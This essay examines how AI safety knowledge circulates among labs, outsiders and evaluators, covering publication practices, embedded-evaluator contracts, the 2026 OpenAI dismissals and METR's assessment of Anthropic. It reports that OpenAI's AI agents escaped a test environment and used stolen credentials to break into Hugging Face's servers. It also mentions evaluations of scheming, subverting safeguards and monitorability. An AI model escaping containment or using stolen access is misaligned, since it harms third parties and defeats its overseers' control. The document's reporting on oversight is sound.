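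Some fellowships lead directly to jobs at a company. Anthropic reports that over 80 per cent of the first fellows in its programme produced papers and more than 40 per cent then joined the company full time. This gives outsiders a way in, but those who take the job become bound by the employer's confidentiality rules.

Many alignment researchers post their findings first on LessWrong, a public discussion site. Its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, is more selective. Transformer reports that new members must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and that a job in the field is not enough. In principle, someone with no contacts can earn that trust, as one would expect of an efficient group. But the existing members decide what counts as good work, and they may favor research that resembles their own.

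Private drafts have no admission procedure. In 2022 the proposal *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* described researchers sharing online documents with people they trusted, a practice that was hard to extend safely to people they didn't know. It suggested a central hub where anyone could submit sensitive work but only approved people could read it. About a dozen people in the field gave their opinions, and none was enthusiastic about helping to run it. The author concluded that employees of large organisations would probably submit only what they were willing to publish anyway. NIH's biologists had similarly filled their exchange with nearly finished papers.

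Access to informal news also depends on where a researcher lives. The field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where, according to Transformer, safety researchers commonly have close friends or partners at the labs. Someone in another city can read the same posts but will miss private conversations, such as a lab employee mentioning over dinner that a method has failed.

Funding is concentrated as well. Transformer, whose main funder is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that Coefficient had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts 120 conference papers that credit Coefficient, and ten that credit the next most credited philanthropic funder. One foundation's opinion of a newcomer could therefore matter a great deal, especially at a non-profit. But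 those 120 are only about one in twenty of the papers examined, so most conference authors evidently found support elsewhere.

Little is known about who the insiders are. Olson (2026) estimated roughly in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety at the labs might all fit on one transatlantic flight. A group that small could depend heavily on personal acquaintance. The co-authorship studies sort people by employer or subject and do not report their sex, race or nationality, so they can't show whether AI safety has the gaps that Barnes and colleagues found in computer science.

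### What frontier labs publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one dealt with using human feedback in training, and 19 with interpreting what happens inside a model. None dealt with controlling a model that might work against its developers. The newest count, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers papers relevant to extreme risks.

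| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| 2026, to 31 May | 8 | 5 | 7 |

The total rose from 34 papers in 2024 to 38 in 2025 because Anthropic published almost twice as many, while the other two companies published fewer. These numbers are small, and the institute took over the list from another compiler partway through 2025, so a change of two or three papers means little. The table also can't show what share of their findings the companies release, so a lab that doubled its safety research without publishing more papers would look no more secretive.

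Outsiders rely heavily on the research that AI companies do publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared companies with leading American universities and found that safety and reliability papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had far more citations than those from any of the universities.

Evidence about unpublished work comes mainly from employees. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay a MATS fellow wrote in summer 2025, collects several accounts. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that most of its safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk. Both may be right, because French-Owen was describing a large effort aimed mostly at practical problems such as hate speech, abuse and self-harm. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, recalled resistance to several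 projects that drew attention to existential risk. Gao conceded that colleagues who tried to do the same work might feel pressure that he did not.

A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Researchers who expected a refusal sometimes didn't start a project, so counting the papers OpenAI has held back would miss the projects they never started.

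The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that "strategic" papers on generative AI at Google DeepMind had to wait six months, and that authors had to convince several staff members before publishing. Nobody outside the company knows how many safety papers count as strategic. Two Anthropic researchers told the essay's author, in 2023 and 2025, that staff were largely free to publish safety work but didn't publish all of it, partly because writing papers takes time.

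According to the essay, such ordinary reasons probably explain most unpublished safety research, just as geneticists who withheld data most often blamed the effort of sharing it. Companies also have good reason to hide the details of an attack that still works on a released model. Other motives would be harder to defend. For example, if a lab discovered a safety technique that was too expensive to use, publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab wasn't using it. No employee in the essay describes such a case, so this remains a suspicion.

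In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. The public description does not mention techniques for making models safer. This fits von Hippel's expectation that rivals would share warnings about hazards but not techniques that win customers.

Publication doesn't always give outsiders enough information to check a claim. For example, a company may announce that its model refuses 94 per cent of harmful prompts. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) points out that companies making such claims typically withhold the prompts, the instructions to the people who rated the answers, and the reasons for the pass mark. Without these, outsiders can't repeat the test or judge whether 94 per cent is a good result.

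### How far ahead insiders are

Nobody appears to have measured lead time in AI safety. For papers covered by DeepMind's reported embargo, an insider who hears the result as soon as the work is done would have a lead of at least six months. That is slightly longer than the typical lead NIH's memos gave biologists over journal readers. The only other figure is a guess by Lennart Finke, who compared the labs' public output in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* but had not worked at one. He supposed that successful results would come out after "a 6 month delay or so". Another commenter replied that the labs rarely publish research that improves their most capable models, though many still release commercially useful safety work.

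There is some evidence that news of breakthroughs travels ahead of publication. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former member of OpenAI's technical staff as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". That would help people at neighbouring labs and their friends. But we can't tell from one person's remark how quickly the news spreads, whether it reaches universities, or how much detail is lost.

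Researchers could measure the lead much as Garvey and his colleagues did in the 1960s. They could ask lab researchers when they first described each of their published results to someone outside the company, then ask other researchers in the area when they first heard of it. A random sample of conference authors would be better than a list of names from the labs, because the labs would tend to name people they already knew. The survey would still miss results that were never published.

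Like the surveys of the 1960s, this survey couldn't show whether hearing about research early improves anyone's work. MATS could test whether its fellowship improves fellows' research by using a lottery to select among applicants near the cut-off, then comparing the later research of those admitted with that of those turned away.

### Whether closeness helps or harms

Supporters of a close-knit field argue that it saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen members for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. If advanced AI could do catastrophic harm within a few years,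 it is more useful to have a friend catch an error this week than to wait months for a referee to find it.

Trust also lets people share what they could not responsibly publish. A safety researcher who comes across a technique that would make dangerous models cheaper to train may ask a trusted colleague whether it matters without making it public. David's theory supports this, because leaks are easier to trace in small groups. But the field also publishes much of its work on free websites, where strangers can read and criticise it long before a journal would have printed it.

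The argument against close networks is that people who know, fund and hire one another can mistake agreement for evidence. The publication Transformer quotes researchers who study claims of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They warn that a small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers on scheming, and that people who already fear such behaviour may be too quick to see it. They compare this with research on ape language fifty years ago, when researchers read too much into what their animals did. Sincere and clever researchers can still share the same mistakes, and in AI safety those mistakes may affect what companies release and what governments allow.

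Outside checks are often missing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. None of the listed work on alignment safety cases had been through formal peer review, and two of the papers had three authors in common (Korbak, Hilton and Irving). Peer review might not have caught any errors, since referees in machine learning are overworked and some use chatbots to do their reviews, but it would at least have put the arguments in front of readers the authors had not chosen.

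Closeness can also lead to repeated work. Researchers who study language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers, rediscover existing methods because they ignore the usual academic venues. When the AI researcher David Krueger asked people outside universities why they did not publish in those venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Secrecy at the labs adds to the waste. Outsiders have to guess what the labs are doing, so they may repeat a lab's experiment, or skip an obvious one because they assume a lab has already tried it.

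Two studies measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, the neighbouring field that deals with present harms such as biased decisions. In one, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. If two groups of similar size mixed at random, about half would. They also found that the 1 per cent of authors with the most connections lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so it mostly reflects how much any such network depends on its best-connected members. About half of the authors with two or more papers had worked in both fields, so the divide is less sharp than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests.

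In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model rate how far 3,555 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field. The model classified 95.4 per cent as not engaging. Many of these papers may have had no reason to, since a paper on a narrow technical problem need not discuss fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that separation can lead one field to reinvent the other's ideas without citing them, but they did not count how often this happens.

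The evidence for groupthink is weaker than the evidence for separation. It consists mostly of complaints from critics and neighbours, and at least one well-connected group has changed its mind in public. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it was giving up its aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks and turning to more practical work. Under David's model, one would expect such a correction to come from newcomers or people at the edge of the network.

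Urgency is a convincing reason for a researcher to message a trusted friend before writing a paper, but it doesn't justify leaving a harmless result unpublished a year later, when someone outside the network may be wasting months on the same problem.

### Partial insiders

Some safety researchers think the line between insiders and outsiders is part of the problem. Lab employees have advantages such as access to a model's internals and training data, computing power, knowledge of the company's plans, and a chance to influence its decisions. They also have constraints, such as confidentiality agreements, shares in the company, and friends who might resent criticism. A partial insider, such as an embedded evaluator, would have some of these advantages without being an employee.

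The argument for creating more partial insiders is that labs choose to bundle these advantages and could separate them. An academic might get access to a model's internals for one experiment without learning anything about the next product. Labs already restrict what many of their own employees can see, so adding more levels of access may be workable, though each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. The main benefit is that a partial insider can study a lab's models and still criticise the lab. An earlier proposal would have let outsiders join a lab's private research space under a confidentiality agreement. Its author worried that few would want to, because academics need to publish.

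Most outsiders currently get much less access. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI typically offer researchers up to $1,000 of free use of their standard models and reserve deeper access for a few testing partners. Google DeepMind has a research fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, and recipients may also get access to its models and research infrastructure.

Supporters advise people who want to become partial insiders to get promising results on an openly available model, ask a lab to repeat the experiment on its own model, and have friends at the lab vouch for them. This is sensible advice for people who have such friends, but for everyone else an open application like the one for DeepMind's fund is a better route, provided that reviewers look at the work before they see the applicant's name.

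## From personal contacts to contracts between AI companies and outside evaluators

Friends at a lab can help an outsider only as far as their employer allows. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over their handling of sensitive information. Two of them had worked closely with people outside the company. By mid-November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced contracts that set out what outside evaluators may see and publish.

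### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

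OpenAI has described the offence only in general terms. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company first accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, and later of a pattern of misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said on 9 October that they had violated "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

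Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their own account the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. When *Fortune* asked, the company did not link the firings to METR. Wang says she was told she was fired for opening an executive's e-mail. She had received access to the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and she says she reported the mistake within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad behaviour.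 He says senior people at OpenAI supported this work and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three deny leaking a story about a less monitorable model design to *The Information*, a technology news site.

Both sides agree that OpenAI cited the handling of information as its reason, and that OpenAI had brought METR in. Wang also accepts that she accidentally opened a sensitive message. They disagree about whether the rules were clear, whether the three broke them and whether their views on safety played any part. Outsiders can't settle these questions, because OpenAI has not said which rule each person broke, and the researchers have an interest in describing their conduct favourably. Both accounts could also be partly true, since someone can share a document in good faith and still break a rule.

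The dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to outsiders even if OpenAI is right about every violation. In David's theory, expelling a cheat protects sharing because the other members know what she did. OpenAI's remaining staff lack that information, so a cautious employee might stop talking to evaluators. Korbak and colleagues say people are already afraid to speak. They asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

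### What the contracts allow

Earlier evaluators had much less freedom. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Evaluators also often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

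On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and desks. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of what the company knows could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. The company therefore wants evaluators to examine the evidence privately and publish reasoned conclusions.

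OpenAI named four evaluators a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will assess | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
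| Goodfire, an interpretability company | What happens inside models during training | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |

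Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot with OpenAI in which Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. The paper calls this right to describe the limits on Apollo's own work "meta-transparency".

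Apollo may publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This resembles the Gordon rule, under which a listener needs the speaker's approval to publish what they heard, except that Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Transluce accepted a tighter restriction, which it describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It controls its own report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can also request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and tell the public what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

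The ban on discussing internal models keeps some of the most useful information from the public. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an unreleased model, the board committee would learn of it, but the public would learn of it only if the same problem appeared in a released model.

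Goodfire will publish findings as its work progresses, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Such work may be valuable, but it differs from telling the public whether OpenAI's assurances are true. OpenAI's general rules for all four evaluators also cover conflicts of interest, disputes and when the evaluators may disclose problems.

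In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the access was far narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

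Like Collins's laser builders, an evaluator who can talk only to approved staff may not know which details to ask about. An employee with an unwelcome concern would also have to accept OpenAI hearing about the conversation, which is a lot to ask so soon after the dismissals. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

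Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge, and on the published terms he is right. Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much less access. OpenAI kept METR, but the fear about reduced access was reasonable.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

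METR's first major report under the newer kind of agreement, published on 5 November, estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models rapidly improve their successors may have little time to notice and fix a dangerous fault. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before Anthropic announced employee-like access. METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

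METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines scores from many tests:

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
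| Range under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not hold for messier work. News reports left most of this out. AP (2026) opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

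Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. According to a notice at the top of the report, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report then lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

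Disclosing these gaps is much better than hiding them. Readers can at least see that the published figures are not the main reason for METR's conclusions, but they can't tell whether the missing evidence would persuade anyone else. METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to read it. Another competent evaluator might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

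Access did allow METR to correct an impression Anthropic had given the public. In August the company had published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The public report did not show how close the company's estimate was to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

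In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can check a small part of this by testing released models themselves, but they have to trust METR for the rest. METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for future assessments, which could make its staff reluctant to press a disagreement. The report contains no sign that this happened, but readers cannot check independently.

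Outsiders waited more than a decade for evidence that let them check the US Senate committee's assurance about DES. AI companies could shorten such a wait by showing the same redacted evidence to a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the company or METR, and letting it publish whether it agreed. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

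### Sharing among the companies

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Von Hippel would have expected this, because a method that doubles the speed of research is the kind of know-how that firms keep from their rivals. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might notice both making the same mistake, but its duty of confidentiality to each would make it hard to warn the other.

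The companies' 2025 agreement through the Frontier Model Forum allows them to warn one another directly about threats and vulnerabilities, but university researchers are not party to it.

In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies also plan to create a body that would set safety standards. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

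Such cooperation can conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Suppose OpenAI tells Google about an attack that defeats both companies' safeguards. Both can fix the fault, and neither has promised to compete less. The legal risk is much greater if they agree to delay their next models by six months, even if the delay makes everyone safer, because competition might have brought customers those models sooner.

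Lehane said that the companies did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to steal data. The exemption would remove doubts about whether companies may exchange warnings, but as described it would not cover an agreement to slow down.

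The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a special antitrust exemption, though many wanted the government to issue guidance. One recalled that industries had often used safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Another cited the Supreme Court case *National Society of Professional Engineers* as a reason to doubt that regulators could weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all. The Chamber did not publish the number of replies or name the people it quoted, so "most" may mean only a handful of people.

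The experts were answering a question about limiting competition, so their opposition to an exemption is little evidence of whether companies may exchange warnings. Balesni's work falls somewhere between limiting competition and exchanging warnings. Companies that tell one another how to keep models monitorable are sharing safety knowledge, but if they promise not to build models that people can't monitor, they are agreeing to limit their products, and a competitor that had invested in such a design might object. Government guidance on such promises would probably be more useful to safety researchers than a general statement that cooperation is welcome.

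### Who gains access and who still waits

Contracts have mostly given more access to organisations that already had some. Apollo had previously worked with OpenAI on methods to stop models from scheming. METR had published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and had tested the internal monitoring systems of both companies. There were also personal links: Balesni helped to found Apollo, and Korbak once worked at Anthropic. A company has good reason to start with people whose conduct it knows, as David's theory would predict, but this does not help equally capable evaluators it does not know. Anthropic has looked somewhat beyond its existing contacts by working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and by opening discussions with Hugging Face.

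Evaluators also need money and staff. METR and Transluce protect their independence by refusing payment from the companies, so they need other funders to pay their researchers. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A university group that wanted to lend six people to a lab for four months would also need a generous funder. Staffing is further limited because OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible. Attackers have already stolen one of METR's access keys and probed its public systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But a company that chooses its own evaluators could also use such checks to avoid a difficult one.

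Researchers without a contract get the published reports. They may learn from these whether a company's safety claims are credible, which they could rarely learn from a friend at the company. They are less likely to learn that a promising method failed last month, because the evaluators' job is to answer questions about risk. For that kind of news, researchers still depend largely on employees willing to talk, who have more reason to be careful after October.
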